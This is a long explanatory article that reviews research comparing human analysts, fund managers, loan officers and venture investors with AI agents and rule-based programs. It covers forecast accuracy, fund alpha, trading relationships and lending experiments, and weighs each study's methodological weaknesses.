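*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a study by JPMorgan researchers, is one of the most direct comparisons of human and AI analysts. It uses 100 reports that two financial firms wrote on 25 large US companies ahead of the companies' 2025 results. Four AI research agents, which search the web and write long reports, covered the same companies using 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table compares one of the firms with whichever agent did best on each measure, which slightly favors the agents.

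| Measure | Professional firm | Best of four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Report quality, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) | 2.84 | 2.31 |
| Error in revenue forecasts | 10.6% | 18.7% |
| Error in net income forecasts | 7.4% | 14.3% |
| Error in earnings-per-share forecasts | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| Error in free cash flow forecasts | 51.9% | 9.5% |
| Buy and sell calls that were right after three months | 64.5% | 72.7% |
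| Buy and sell calls that were right after six months | 53.3% | 76.9% |

The professionals wrote better reports and were much better at forecasting revenue and net income, but the agents were far better at forecasting free cash flow, the cash left after investment. All four agents also beat the firm on six-month recommendations, getting between 62% and 77% right. The agents' reports were less reliable on facts, with the cited sources supporting between 53% and 86% of claims.

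The six-month result is the most exposed to contamination from later information. The researchers ran the agents after the firms had published their reports, and in some cases after the companies had announced their results. They told the agents to use nothing published after the firm's report, and nearly all of the citations complied, but checking citations can't catch a page that an agent read and did not cite. The 18.7% error in the revenue forecasts is some reassurance, because an agent that had looked up the results should have made smaller errors. The recommendations also cover only 25 companies, in a period when US shares were rising and a habit of recommending purchases would have done well.

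Wang, Ji and colleagues ran a larger contest, on earnings per share for the next quarter. The strongest of their 13 models beat the median analyst's forecast in only 40% to 43% of cases, although the models received the average of the analysts' forecasts along with the report. The researchers did not hide company names or dates in this contest, so some models could have learned the results in training. That would have helped the models, which makes the analysts' win more convincing. But these were small open models, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and much stronger ones now exist.

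*Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested some of those stronger models on 86 assignments designed by experienced fund investors. To stop the models from looking up the answers, the researchers built a database of 3.4 million document versions and let the models open only those available before the forecast date. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 68.1 out of 100. It scored 78.9 on finding and reconciling evidence but 52.5 on forecasting.

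The same study shows that telling a model to use only sources from before a cutoff date can fail. When GPT-6 Astra searched the open web instead of the database, 57% of its runs included sources from after the cutoff. One search for Tesla information from before late March 2026 returned a July page with the sales figures the model was supposed to predict. The database keeps out later sources, but it can't remove what a model learned in training.

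One assignment shows where the models went wrong. In the first half of 2026, the utility AEP brought in $750 million more cash from its operations than a year earlier, but its investment spending, net of other investment items, rose by $1,255 million, so it needed $505 million more from lenders and investors. All eleven models found the figures and did the basic arithmetic, but only five reached the right conclusion about funding.

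On a Tesla assignment, three models earned every point for their supporting analysis and none for their forecasts, because deliveries, revenue and profit margin all turned out differently. A good analyst might have been wrong too. No human analysts took the test, so a score of 52.5 doesn't show whether people forecast better. GPT-6 Astra graded the written parts of the answers, including its own.

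People may still improve these models' work by supervising it. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested the stock recommendations of four chatbots. The chatbots made basic financial mistakes, carried errors from one step to the next, and relied on outdated or invented information. With guidance and supervision they could beat the market, and they were more accurate when they worked from official filings. Some of that guidance could be reusable instructions, which would take much less human work than checking every recommendation.

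In Cao and colleagues' study, the analysts who did better than machines on distressed companies and those with many intangible assets were therefore competing with programs that could score the tone of a report but not follow its argument. Haque and colleagues tested newer models, but on large companies with plenty of public information, where the older program had done best. Professionals still led on revenue there, which suggests that reading ability alone was not enough to match them in 2025. A fair test of the late-2026 models would compare them with analysts on small and troubled companies, using forecasts made before the results exist.

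### What is still soft information?

Much of analysts' value came from reading what few other people had time to read. Programs now routinely process filings, call transcripts and news, though they sometimes draw the wrong conclusions. The information that remains hard for them to use is what nobody has written down.

Site visits still give analysts an edge, but only for some kinds of information. Counting cars outside a store was an expensive way to collect hard information, and satellites now do it for thousands of stores at once. But an analyst who asks a factory manager why a production line has stopped, and notices that the manager avoids the question, learns something that databases don't record.

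Private conversations with senior managers give analysts less of an advantage in the United States than they once did. Since 2000, Regulation FD has generally barred companies from giving important unpublished information to selected people. A chief executive can't legally tell one analyst that sales have collapsed, but can explain how the business works. That explanation may help the analyst see which published figures matter most. This could be especially useful for judging a company whose main assets are research and staff.

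A program can check a chief executive's record by comparing what they promised on five years of earnings calls with what the company delivered, probably more thoroughly than an analyst can. But judging a manager also depends on impressions formed over years of meetings, such as a sense of whether the executive listens to bad news, and these are harder to replace.

The evidence that meeting managers and visiting sites improves analysts' forecasts is indirect. Analysts get better results with distressed companies and intangible assets, as one would expect if it did. But the comparison in the 2022 draft did not include which analysts had met managers or visited sites, so it can't separate the effect of this access from better judgment of public facts. Access may also make forecasts worse, because analysts who depend on it have a reason to stay optimistic. The machine correction for bias reduces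 that problem while keeping whatever the analyst learned.

Machines can get some of this judgment from analysts' reports. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) used language models to pick shares from the text of these reports. The models earned no significant profit from the descriptions of companies and industries, which suggests that the value lay in what analysts wrote about strategy and prospects. Returns were even stronger when the test used only reports from after each model's training cutoff, although that left less than a year of data. An investor could profit this way without speaking to an analyst, but the method still depends on analysts writing the reports.

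## Do funds run by people keep up with funds run by rules?

A correct forecast can still lose money if trading on it costs more than the forecast was worth. Fund returns reflect both forecasting and trading, and they let us compare discretionary funds, where managers make each investment decision, with systematic funds, where a program trades by rules that people designed.

### How to read a fund's return

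A fund may earn a high return only because it took more risk, so researchers estimate its alpha, the return beyond what those risks would be expected to earn. Suppose a fund earns 9% in a year when cash earns 2% and the stock market returns 12%. If the fund usually moves half as much as the market, an investor could have matched its market risk by putting half the money in an index fund and half in cash, which would have earned 7%. The fund's alpha is the difference, 2 percentage points.

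Studies do this for several risks at once:

fund's return above cash = alpha + (sensitivity to each risk × return on that risk) + error.

The risks in the formula can include simple strategies, such as momentum, which means buying shares that have recently risen. If researchers leave a strategy out, its profits appear as alpha.

Trading costs also affect the comparison. Patton and Weller (2018) estimated what mutual funds, which are open to the general public, earned from two strategies that look profitable on paper. After trading costs, typical funds earned little from value (buying shares that are cheap relative to the company's assets) and nothing from momentum. A human-run fund that trails a simulated strategy may therefore be trailing returns that no real fund could achieve. Investors also pay fees. In 2024, 65% of actively managed funds investing in large US companies did worse than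 the S&P 500, according to London Business School.

Average returns can look too high when a database drops funds that have closed. If 80 funds return 8% and 20 lose 10% and close, the true average is 4.4%, but the database shows 8%. Hedge funds, which are private funds for institutions and wealthy investors, report to databases voluntarily. A fund may wait for a good run before joining and then add its past returns, which can also inflate the average.

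### Hedge funds from 1996 to 2014

Harvey, Rattray and colleagues dealt with most of these problems in *Man vs. Machine* (2017). They used returns after trading costs and fees, kept funds that had shut down in the sample, and removed returns from before each fund joined the database. They started with more than 9,000 equity and macro hedge funds. Equity funds trade shares, while macro funds bet on things like interest rates, currencies and commodities.

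The table shows yearly averages. The last column divides alpha by the volatility of the returns that known risks don't explain, so a higher figure means more alpha for the same uncertainty.

| Type of fund | Return above cash | Alpha | Alpha per unit of volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.01% | 4.85% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.86% | 1.57% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.88% | 1.11% | 0.35 |
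| Discretionary equity | 4.09% | 1.22% | 0.25 |

In equity funds, people and programs had almost the same alpha. People earned higher returns, but mainly because they took more stock market risk.

Systematic macro funds had 3.28 points more alpha than discretionary ones. That gap was 1.66 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of two, so chance could plausibly explain it. The systematic funds were also about twice as volatile, and their lead is considerably smaller in the last column.

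The macro result depends on which risks Harvey and colleagues counted. Systematic macro funds tended to do well when markets swung sharply, a kind of insurance that usually costs money. Crediting funds for this protection added 3.21 points a year to the alpha of systematic macro funds and 1.28 points to that of discretionary ones. The researchers left out trend following, the rule of buying futures that have been rising, because few people outside the industry knew it well in 1996. Many systematic macro funds follow trends, so including it would probably have reduced their alpha.

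Harvey had advised Man Group, an investment firm that sells systematic funds, since 2005, and his three co-authors all worked there at some point. They argued that investors' distrust of systematic funds may be unjustified, which is in the firm's interest. But they also wrote that their results did not mean systematic funds were intrinsically better, and the equity figures show no large advantage for these funds.

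Another weakness is how they sorted the funds. They called a fund systematic if its description contained a word such as "algorithm", "computer" or "model". A fund whose manager wrote about using a valuation model would therefore have counted as systematic, even if the manager chose the investments.

Chuang and Kuan (2025), in *Classifying Hedge Fund Strategies with Large Language Models*, sorted funds from the same database with a language model instead. They trained it on macro funds labeled in the database, and it correctly classified 93% of a group held back from training. From 1994 to 2015, systematic funds had higher alpha than discretionary ones in both equity and macro.

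Average returns in the two groups were nearly identical, so the difference comes mainly from the adjustment for risk. Chuang and Kuan used different risk measures from Harvey and colleagues, and they kept only funds with at least three years of returns, which removes funds that failed quickly. The database has no official labels for equity funds, so it is hard to check which sorting was better. Discretionary funds do not have a clear lead in either study.

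### Recessions and crowded trades

Funds run by people may have an edge over funds run by rules during recessions. Simona Abis studied US stock mutual funds from 2000 to 2017 and found that quantitative funds beat discretionary ones outside recessions but did worse during them, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers.

A plausible reason is that recessions, like near-bankruptcies, give a program few examples to learn from. A manager who sees a slump coming can hold more cash, or stop trusting a method that has worked for years. But the pattern rests on only two US recessions in the period. Fernandes (2019), in *The Impact of Quantitative Methods on the Performance of Equity Mutual Funds*, a master's thesis on US funds from 2000 to 2015, found no significant difference between quantitative and other funds in the crisis of 2007–08, though quantitative funds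 did worse overall.

Funds run by rules may also be vulnerable to crowding. If their programs learn from the same public data, many funds may buy the same shares, which raises the price each one pays. The funds may later try to sell together, and their losses would then have little to do with the companies they own.

The newest comparison gives mixed evidence on crowding. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) identified hedge funds that described using AI to predict prices and generate trading signals. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), these funds beat other hedge funds by about half a percentage point a month before 2017. Since then, their lead has been indistinguishable from zero, even for early adopters.

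The AI-driven funds' returns did not move together, which is evidence against crowding. The average correlation between two of them was 0.021, compared with 0.124 between two other funds of the same type. But the study's August 2025 draft reported that AI funds moved together more than others did, so the result seems sensitive to the method. The AI funds' lead could also have faded without crowding, if rivals found the same opportunities in different ways.

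The study doesn't directly compare people with machines, because its "other" funds include systematic ones that use older methods. Only 2.7% of the hedge funds in 2023 were AI-driven. The data end in 2024, before the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026.

### Mutual funds that agreed with a machine

Most funds don't reveal how they use AI, so some researchers try to infer it from what the funds own. In *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance* (2025, revised January 2026), Hu, Rohrer and Zhang trained a neural network to predict share returns from company data, regulatory filings, earnings calls and 697 million news articles. They then measured how far each of about 5,000 US stock funds leaned toward the network's choices between 2002 and 2022.

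In simplified form, the measure is

alignment = sum of (fund's weight − benchmark's weight) × signal,

where the benchmark is the index the fund is supposed to beat, and the signal is +1 for a share that the network expects to do well and −1 for one it expects to do badly. Suppose a fund holds 5% of its money in a favored share that makes up 3% of the index, and 1% in an unfavored share that makes up 4%. The fund scores 2 points for the first and 3 for the second, so its alignment is 5 points.

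The tenth of funds with the highest alignment beat the tenth with the lowest by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjusting for risk. The bottom funds went against the network more than the top funds went with it, so part of the gap probably reflects the bottom funds' poor results. The top funds' lower expenses also account for part of the gap, and low expenses don't necessarily indicate skill.

A fund could score highly on alignment without using machine learning. The network predicts which shares will do well, so anyone who picks good shares, such as a manager who reads annual reports and buys sound companies, will tend to make similar choices.

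In two checks, Hu and colleagues found much higher alignment in funds that advertise their use of AI than in others of the same style, and also in fund companies with more AI-skilled staff. But when they used both alignment and AI staff to predict returns, only alignment helped. They argue that many AI employees do other work, and Hu said in SMU's *Are AI and Big Data Creating Competitive Advantages* (2025) that many funds hire them for marketing or to improve their customer platforms. The same result would also be expected if alignment mostly measured good stock picking, whatever its source.

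Hu and colleagues also conclude that successful managers combined machine learning with human expertise, though their evidence is indirect. Trading on machine-learning signals usually means buying and selling very often, yet the most aligned funds traded relatively little, kept their costs down and did well for long periods and in different market conditions. The researchers infer that skilled people were choosing which signals to follow and when.

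But low turnover is also a reason to doubt that these funds were following such signals, since patient managers who never used machine learning would trade little too. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what each fund's model recommended and which recommendations its managers rejected. The study links agreement with a good model to better returns, without showing what human judgment added.

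### Rerunning 30 years of portfolios

Ed deHaan of Stanford and three colleagues asked how much better managers could have done with public information. Their program, which they also called an AI analyst, reworked the 1990–2020 portfolios of about 3,300 US stock funds (Walsh 2025, *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*). Each quarter it started with a fund's actual holdings and replaced shares it predicted would do badly with similar ones it predicted would do better. It recorded the result, then started again from the manager's real holdings the next quarter.

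According to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025), the researchers retrained the program every year on the data available by then and required it to keep each fund's size and the size of its holdings unchanged. The managers had earned an average of $2.8 million in alpha per quarter, and the program's changes added $17.1 million. The program beat 93% of the managers.

Like Cao and colleagues' AI analyst, the program benefited from hindsight, because it used random forests, a decision-tree method that statisticians only began using widely after 2001. Suzie Noh, one of the researchers, said much of the program's advantage would disappear if every investor used it.

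Trading costs could also remove much of the gain. The program changed about half of its holdings each quarter. For a hypothetical $1.5 billion fund, that means selling $750 million of shares and buying $750 million of others, so every 10 basis points of trading costs comes to $1.5 million. A $17.1 million gain would disappear if costs averaged 114 basis points. That would be very high for shares in large companies, but not for large orders in small ones. The program's main inputs included company size and trading volume, so small, thinly traded shares may have produced some of the gains.

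The researchers also let the program build its own portfolios with few restrictions, and it did just as well as when it started from a manager's holdings. This suggests that the managers' choices gave the program nothing useful, but in Cao and colleagues' study, analysts' forecasts improved the machine's. Analysts may know more about individual companies than fund managers do. Or the managers' holdings may have helped the program, but the requirement to stay close to each fund's style may have canceled the benefit.

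### Hedge funds after ChatGPT

ChatGPT gave fund managers a program that could read for them. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, had ChatGPT read companies' earnings calls and answer 14 questions about each company, such as whether revenue would rise. They then tested whether the answers helped to explain which shares each hedge fund company bought and sold:

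reliance = R² with ChatGPT's answers − R² without them.

R² is the share of variation in a fund company's trades that the data explain. Both calculations included ordinary facts, such as company size and analysts' recommendations. Using a stricter statistical test, the researchers estimated that 21% of hedge fund companies used generative AI in 2022 and close to 60% in 2024. Their survey of hedge fund managers showed a similar rise.

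After mid-2022, hedge fund companies that relied heavily on generative AI improved their performance relative to those that relied on it little, according to difference-in-differences estimates. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of reliance was associated with 2% to 4% more alpha a year. Small and young hedge fund companies did not gain, and neither did other investment companies. The gain was larger at companies that had hired people with AI skills before ChatGPT came out, which suggests that generative AI helped more when people knew how to use it.

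Sheng and colleagues calculated these returns from the shares each company disclosed at the end of a quarter. The returns differ from what investors received because they leave out fees, trading costs, bets against shares, and anything bought and sold within the quarter.

Goyal (2025), in a discussion also titled *Generative AI and Asset Management*, believed the central result but criticized the measure. Adding variables never lowers R², so every hedge fund company appears to rely on ChatGPT at least a little, even in years before it existed. If a company trades 60 different stocks and none of the data is useful, adding 14 answers still raises R² by 14/59, or about 0.24, on average. Average reliance in the study was 0.26, and most of the data came from before ChatGPT's release. Companies that trade few stocks will tend to get high scores, and they may have done well after 2022 for other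 reasons.

Goyal also pointed out that the reliance measure ignores direction, so a fund that did the opposite of what ChatGPT suggested could score highly. The August 2025 version of the paper addresses this by looking at individual trades. Those that agreed with ChatGPT earned an average of 2.57% in a quarter, compared with 0.35% for those that disagreed. This makes it more likely that ChatGPT's answers were useful, but managers could have reached the same conclusions by listening to the calls themselves.

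The gains seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that AI-driven funds had lost their lead by then, but the two studies look at different uses of AI. Chen and colleagues counted funds in which AI produced the trading signals. At many of the companies in the ChatGPT study, managers probably used it to help them read and then made their own decisions.

### What averages can show about one manager

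Fund managers can be very skilled even if their average alpha is low. Before costs, investors as a group earn the market's return, so one investor's gain over the market is another's loss. If every manager became twice as skilled, their average alpha would hardly change.

Differences between funds of the same kind were much larger than differences between people and rules. In Harvey and colleagues' study, the alpha of a fund at the 75th percentile was 5.9 to 10.5 points higher than that of a fund at the 25th percentile, depending on the type. Some of that spread was luck, and it takes a long time to tell how much. The number of standard errors between a fund's alpha and zero is roughly

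alpha per unit of volatility × √years.

A manager with a ratio of 0.5 would need 16 years of returns to reach two standard errors, and one with a ratio of 0.25, the average for discretionary equity funds as a group, would need 64 years.

Testing thousands of funds at once creates the opposite problem. If 1,000 managers have no skill, about 50 will still pass a test that unskilled managers pass by luck 5% of the time. Chuang and Kuan corrected for this and found that 10% to 20% of funds had positive alpha, among both discretionary and systematic funds. *Machine Learning the Skill of Mutual Fund Managers*, which Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia co-wrote, reports that a fund's recent performance and the money flowing into it help to predict which funds will do well for more than three years. So some funds seem to be better than others, whether people or programs choose the investments.

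A fund's return also doesn't separate a manager's judgment from habit. *Mimicking Finance* (Cohen, Lu and Nguyen, 2026) found that a program could predict the direction of 71% of mutual fund managers' trades from their past behavior. Suppose a manager's predictable trades only match the market, the other 29% beat it by 2% a year, and all the trades are the same size. The fund would beat the market by 0.58% a year before fees but trail it after a 0.7% fee, even though its manager was adding something the program could not.

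## What do relationships add to loans, block trades and private deals?

A fund manager whose forecasts are no better than a rival's may still earn more because a broker calls that manager first when a large block of shares comes up for sale, or because a bond dealer charges that manager less. People credit such advantages to relationships, which can do four different things: bring unpublished information, let one party reveal its plans without the other exploiting them, provide someone willing to trade when most others have stopped, and get an investor into a deal that others never hear about.

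Drawing out unpublished information and deciding whom to trust with a secret both take judgment. Trading in a crisis mainly takes money and a reason to risk it. Access to a deal may take no skill, since a bank can favor customers simply because they are its biggest.

### How brokers place large blocks of shares

Traders call the private market where brokers place blocks the upstairs market, and the exchange's order book the downstairs market. *Does an Electronic Stock Exchange Need an Upstairs Market?* (Bessembinder and Venkataraman, 2002) describes how the upstairs market worked in Paris in the late 1990s. An investment firm gave its order to a broker, usually one it had dealt with for years. The broker could send the order to the exchange, take the other side of the trade, or look for other investors who would. Brokers talked to many large investors every day, so they had some idea of what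 each one owned and might want to trade. Those investors learned the size of the block but not whose order it was.

A broker's knowledge can lower the cost of a block trade in two ways. The economist Sanford Grossman pointed out that many large investors would trade at the right price but don't post orders publicly. An order sent to the exchange misses these investors, but a broker can call them. Duane Seppi argued that a broker can also vouch for a customer. For example, the broker may ask a seller to promise not to sell any more for a while. A seller who has revealed the whole order gives up nothing by agreeing, but one who expects bad news and wants to keep selling could lose money by keeping the promise.

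A known customer gets a better price because the buyer is less worried that the seller is hiding bad news. Suppose a fund wants to sell $10 million of shares, and a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that the seller knows of news that will cut the price by 5%. The buyer needs a discount of 50 basis points (10% × 5%) to break even on that risk. If a broker vouches for the seller and the buyer's estimate drops to 2%, the discount falls to 10 basis points and the seller saves $40,000.

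Bessembinder and Venkataraman analyzed 92,170 block trades in 225 French stocks from April 1997 to March 1998. Brokers arranged about a third of these trades privately. The private trades were mostly the larger ones and made up 67% of block trading volume. The costs in the table are in basis points and include any price movement in the three days before the trade.

| | Arranged privately | Order book |
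|---|---|---|
| Average size of trade | About $2.3 million | About $0.6 million |
| Total cost of a sale | 59.4 | 73.7 |
| Lasting fall in price after a sale | 11 | 57 |
| Total cost of a purchase | 65.9 | 119.2 |
| Lasting rise in price after a purchase | 64.2 | 156.8 |

The lasting price changes support Seppi's argument. If private sellers had often known bad news, the price would have stayed down after they sold, but it hardly did, even though their trades were about four times as large.

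To test Grossman's argument, the researchers used 80 of the stocks, for which the exchange calculated the cost of sending a normal-sized block to the order book all at once. When the private trades took place, that cost averaged 73 basis points for purchases and 85 for sales, while brokers' customers paid 21 and 23. In a later version, Venkataraman and Bessembinder (2003) put the private cost at 20% of the cost of trading against the displayed orders, or 35% after counting hidden orders. These comparisons overstate the brokers' advantage, because few traders would send a whole block to the exchange at once.

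Customers also chose which orders to give to brokers. After correcting for this, Bessembinder and Venkataraman estimated that a randomly chosen block would have cost more on average to trade through a broker than on the electronic market, by 41 basis points for a sale and 64 for a purchase. But brokers were cheaper for customers who could convince others that they had no private information, or who knew when the order book was unusually thin.

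Brokers can't keep a block trade entirely secret, because they have to tell potential counterparties about it. Keim and Madhavan (1996), in *The Upstairs Market for Large-Block Transactions*, studied 5,625 US trades between 1985 and 1992 and found that prices moved further before the trade date when the block was larger. That would happen if news leaked while brokers were searching. But some investors buy because a price has already risen, which would produce a similar pattern without any leak.

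### Why bond dealers charge regular customers less

*Relationship Trading in OTC Markets* (Hendershott, Li and colleagues, 2019) measures the value of trading relationships in the corporate bond market. It uses regulatory records that name both parties in about a million trades by 4,324 US insurers between 2001 and mid-2014. Almost 30% of the insurers that traded in a given year used only one dealer, although more than 400 were active.

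In their model, the dealer and the customer bargain, and the price falls between the most the customer would pay and the least the dealer would accept:

price = w × (bond's value to the customer) + (1 − w) × (dealer's cost − value of future business).

Suppose a bond is worth $100.40 to an insurer, the dealer can get it for $100.00, and w, the dealer's bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.5. The insurer pays $100.20 if the dealer expects no future business from it, and $100.15 if the dealer expects future business worth 10 cents. An insurer that spreads its trades over more dealers gets more competition and faster trades, but each dealer expects less future business and gives a smaller discount.

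The trading records fit this pattern. With N as the number of dealers an insurer used in the previous year, the estimated cost in basis points was

cost = 0.32N − 6.29 ln N + other factors.

| Number of dealers | Cost compared with using one dealer |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8.8 basis points lower |
| 10 | 11.6 basis points lower |
| 20 | 12.8 basis points lower |
| 40 | 10.7 basis points lower |

Trading costs were lowest at about 20 dealers, but going from 20 to 40 raised them by only about 2 basis points, much less than an insurer saved by adding its first few dealers. For most insurers, competition between dealers mattered more than loyalty to one of them. Because insurers chose how many dealers to use, one that moved from a single dealer to 20 would not necessarily save 12.8 basis points.

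Many insurers may have stayed with one dealer because they traded too little to divide their business among several. Dealers also supplied services such as research and the chance to buy newly issued bonds. Hendershott and colleagues calculated that every type of insurer would pay more if trading became anonymous and dealers could not expect the same customer to return. Insurers that traded infrequently would face the largest increase. The calculation assumes that all trades still go through dealers, so it doesn't predict what would happen if an order book replaced them.

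*Relationship discounts in corporate bond trading* (Jurkatis, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2023) examines why dealers give these discounts, using newer regulatory records that cover all kinds of customers. It measures a relationship by the customer's share of the dealer's past trading. The top 1% of customers paid about half as much as the median customer, a difference of 4.6 basis points that saved each of them around £1.3 million a year.

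The researchers tested three possible reasons. Dealers might reward customers who bring them the most profit, those who take unwanted bonds off their hands, or those whose orders reveal where prices are heading. The researchers found evidence for the first two but none for the third. When trading costs jumped in the COVID-19 crisis of 2020, the discount more than doubled to over 10 basis points, but dealers gave it almost exclusively to customers who regularly bought bonds the dealer had just taken from someone else. The dealers were therefore largely returning help they had received.

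Dealers may also reward loyal customers in ways that trading prices don't show. *Shadow Discounts*, by Lee, Lotti and colleagues, followed pairs of customers and dealers in the US corporate bond market and found no evidence that customers got better trading terms after joining an electronic platform. This seems to contradict Hendershott and Madhavan's finding that electronic auctions were cheaper for most trades. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that dealers also sell newly issued bonds, so a dealer who fears losing a customer to a platform could leave trading prices alone and offer that customer more of the next new bond. A comparison of trading costs would miss that benefit.

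### Loan officers and what they know

A bank that lends to a small business has no market price to consult, so it depends more on what its own staff find out. Much of what they learn is soft information, which is harder to store and pass on than numbers, as Liberti and Petersen (2018) explain in *Information*. Suppose a loan officer has known a baker for ten years and believes she will repay, although her accounts look weak. Head office can't check that belief, so it must either ignore it or let the officer decide. An officer with that freedom can also misuse it, for example by approving doubtful loans to meet a sales target.

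In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) randomly assigned 140,000 car loan applications to human or automated underwriting (deciding whether to lend and on what terms). The program's loans had higher interest rates, earned 10.2% more profit each and had 6.8% fewer defaults. For example, if 100 in every 1,000 human-approved loans defaulted, about 93 of the program's would.

In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people did about as well as the program on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on riskier and more complex ones. Stock analysts showed nearly the opposite pattern, doing best against a program on companies in distress. The difference is probably due to the number of examples. A car lender sees thousands of risky borrowers and soon learns which of them repaid, so a program has plenty of data on risky loans even though people find them hard to judge.

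The program also outperformed underwriters by a wider margin where they had the most opportunity to put their own interests ahead of the lender's. Indarte (2021), who discussed the study at a conference, asked whether the program did better because of incentives or because it used information better. If incentives were the main cause, the lender might have closed part of the gap by changing how it paid its staff.

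Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied lenders that provided trade credit, which means selling goods to other businesses and letting them pay later. The lenders already used an outside company's credit-scoring model to make monthly credit decisions. The researchers had the company add a slider to its software that let a lender adjust the model's result, and randomly gave the slider to half of the lenders. Lenders with the slider moved away from the credit limits that the model recommended. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, reports that larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders followed.

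The two experiments reached different conclusions about whether discretion helps, but they also made different comparisons. Jansen and colleagues compared people with a program and found that the program performed better. Costello and colleagues compared a model alone with a model that people could overrule, and found that the people added value. The lenders' knowledge probably differed too. A supplier sees a customer's orders every month and may hear that a large contract is about to start, while a car lender may deal with an applicant only once. The result from Costello and colleagues is weaker evidence than the random assignment suggests, because lenders chose when to overrule the model. They may have overruled it for customers they were already watching closely, and that attention alone could have improved payment.

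At a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, people made the loan decisions from 2016 to 2020, an AI model made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers have since made them after seeing the model's recommendation, according to *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), a presentation by the researchers who studied the company. Their paper, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), found that officers added more profit to the model's recommendations when they used more soft information, and less when their own interests got in the way. The officers' written comments covered topics such as a borrower's business prospects, family support, and the circumstances behind a lawsuit or cash shortage.

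The company brought back its loan officers, which suggests that it saw some value in them. But the economy also changed between the three periods, so comparing profits from each period would not show how much the officers added.

How a lender asks its loan officers to use a model may matter as much as whether it keeps them. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations instead of automatically accepting them (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026).

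Some car lenders still rely mainly on people, despite results like Jansen and colleagues'. Khoei, who studied car loans during the COVID-19 pandemic, suggests that human underwriters protect lenders when conditions change in ways a model's training data did not cover. If so, a lender might reasonably pay for people who do slightly worse than a model in ordinary years, and an experiment run only in those years would miss their benefit.

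### What investors learn in private meetings

Loan officers question borrowers, and fund managers question the executives of companies whose shares they own. IR Impact's *How IROs can navigate potentially perilous private meetings* (2023) describes a survey of more than 300 investors, who attended an average of 23 such meetings each per quarter. Regulation FD limits what executives can reveal, but investors can still pick up clues. An analyst told Fortune (2016) that he watches whether executives tense up at a question or glance at their finance chief, which he called "an advantage" but "not a violation" of the rules.

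In *What Are We Meeting For?*, Solomon and Soltes (2015) studied one company's records of all its one-on-one meetings between senior managers and investors, more than 900 over six years. Investors who attended were more likely to trade the company's shares, and Solomon and Soltes concluded that the meetings helped some investors make better-informed trades. Larger investors were more likely to get a meeting, according to an earlier summary by Solomon and Soltes. The evidence comes from a single company, and investors may also ask for a meeting because they are already thinking of trading, which probably explains some of the link between meetings and trades.

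*The Benefits of Access* (Becht, Franks and Wagner, 2025) used language models to analyze the content of 4,700 private meetings between a large investment firm and the companies it owned shares in. Senior-level meetings provided mostly soft information about the company and little about its industry or the market. Only 0.4% of all the meetings, or about 19, touched on important unpublished facts.

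The firm's fund managers traded more after meetings that senior executives attended, that the managers rated unusually good or bad, or that had a strongly positive or negative tone. The published version of *The Benefits of Access* reports that portfolios based on the meetings could significantly outperform. These results are stronger evidence that meetings gave an advantage than the analysts' record on distressed companies is, because they link trades to particular conversations. A program could turn thousands of these conversations into usable signals, but someone from the investment firm had to take part in them first.

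### Choosing start-ups

Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, should be a good place to look for human judgment. A start-up has no past results to analyze, and a few huge successes produce most of the profit. Many investors say they rely on gut feeling and pattern recognition, according to *Machine Learning about Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025).

In *Venture Capital (Mis)allocation in the Age of AI*, Lyonnet and Stern (2022) tested venture capitalists' choices using official data on French entrepreneurs. The data included companies without venture funding, so the researchers could see how those companies fared too. They trained a program to predict how well each new company would do, and found that investors had backed some companies that predictably did badly and passed over others that predictably did well.

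*Venture Capital (Mis)Allocation in the Age of AI* attributes this partly to investors looking for founders who resemble the most successful ones. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 founders become stars, and 40 of those 100 went to an elite school, as did 990 of the other 9,900. The school is a useful clue, because 3.9% of its graduates become stars, compared with 0.7% of the other founders. But an investor who backs all of its graduates and no one else will choose 990 founders who don't become stars and miss 60 of the 100 who do.

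These results show that investors make predictable mistakes, but they don't show that the program would invest better. Venture funds give companies money and advice, which can change how well the companies do. Some of the promising companies may not have wanted outside investors. A fund's profit also depends on the price it pays, and the best founders can choose among several offers. A fund that always gets to see these founders has an advantage that a better forecast would not replace.

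Meetings may also matter in venture capital. Fu and Taylor (2024), in *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital*, used mobile phone signals to measure how long investors and start-up employees met before an investment. Investors spent less time in meetings when they were busy, when the start-up was far away, or when other investors were competing for the deal. Investments that followed shorter meetings had more volatile results, as one would expect if meetings reduce uncertainty. Those results were not necessarily worse on average, and investors seem to have weighed the time a meeting took against what they would learn.

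### How AI has changed deal-making

AI tools now help venture investors find and vet companies, while people make the final decision. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) bases this finding on interviews with people introducing the tools at their firms, and identifies gut feeling and "socially grounded conviction" as two key human abilities. But investors also cite gut feeling to explain the kind of choices in which Lyonnet and Stern found predictable mistakes. So people have kept the decision without much evidence that they make it better, and the interviews can't settle this because they don't compare results.

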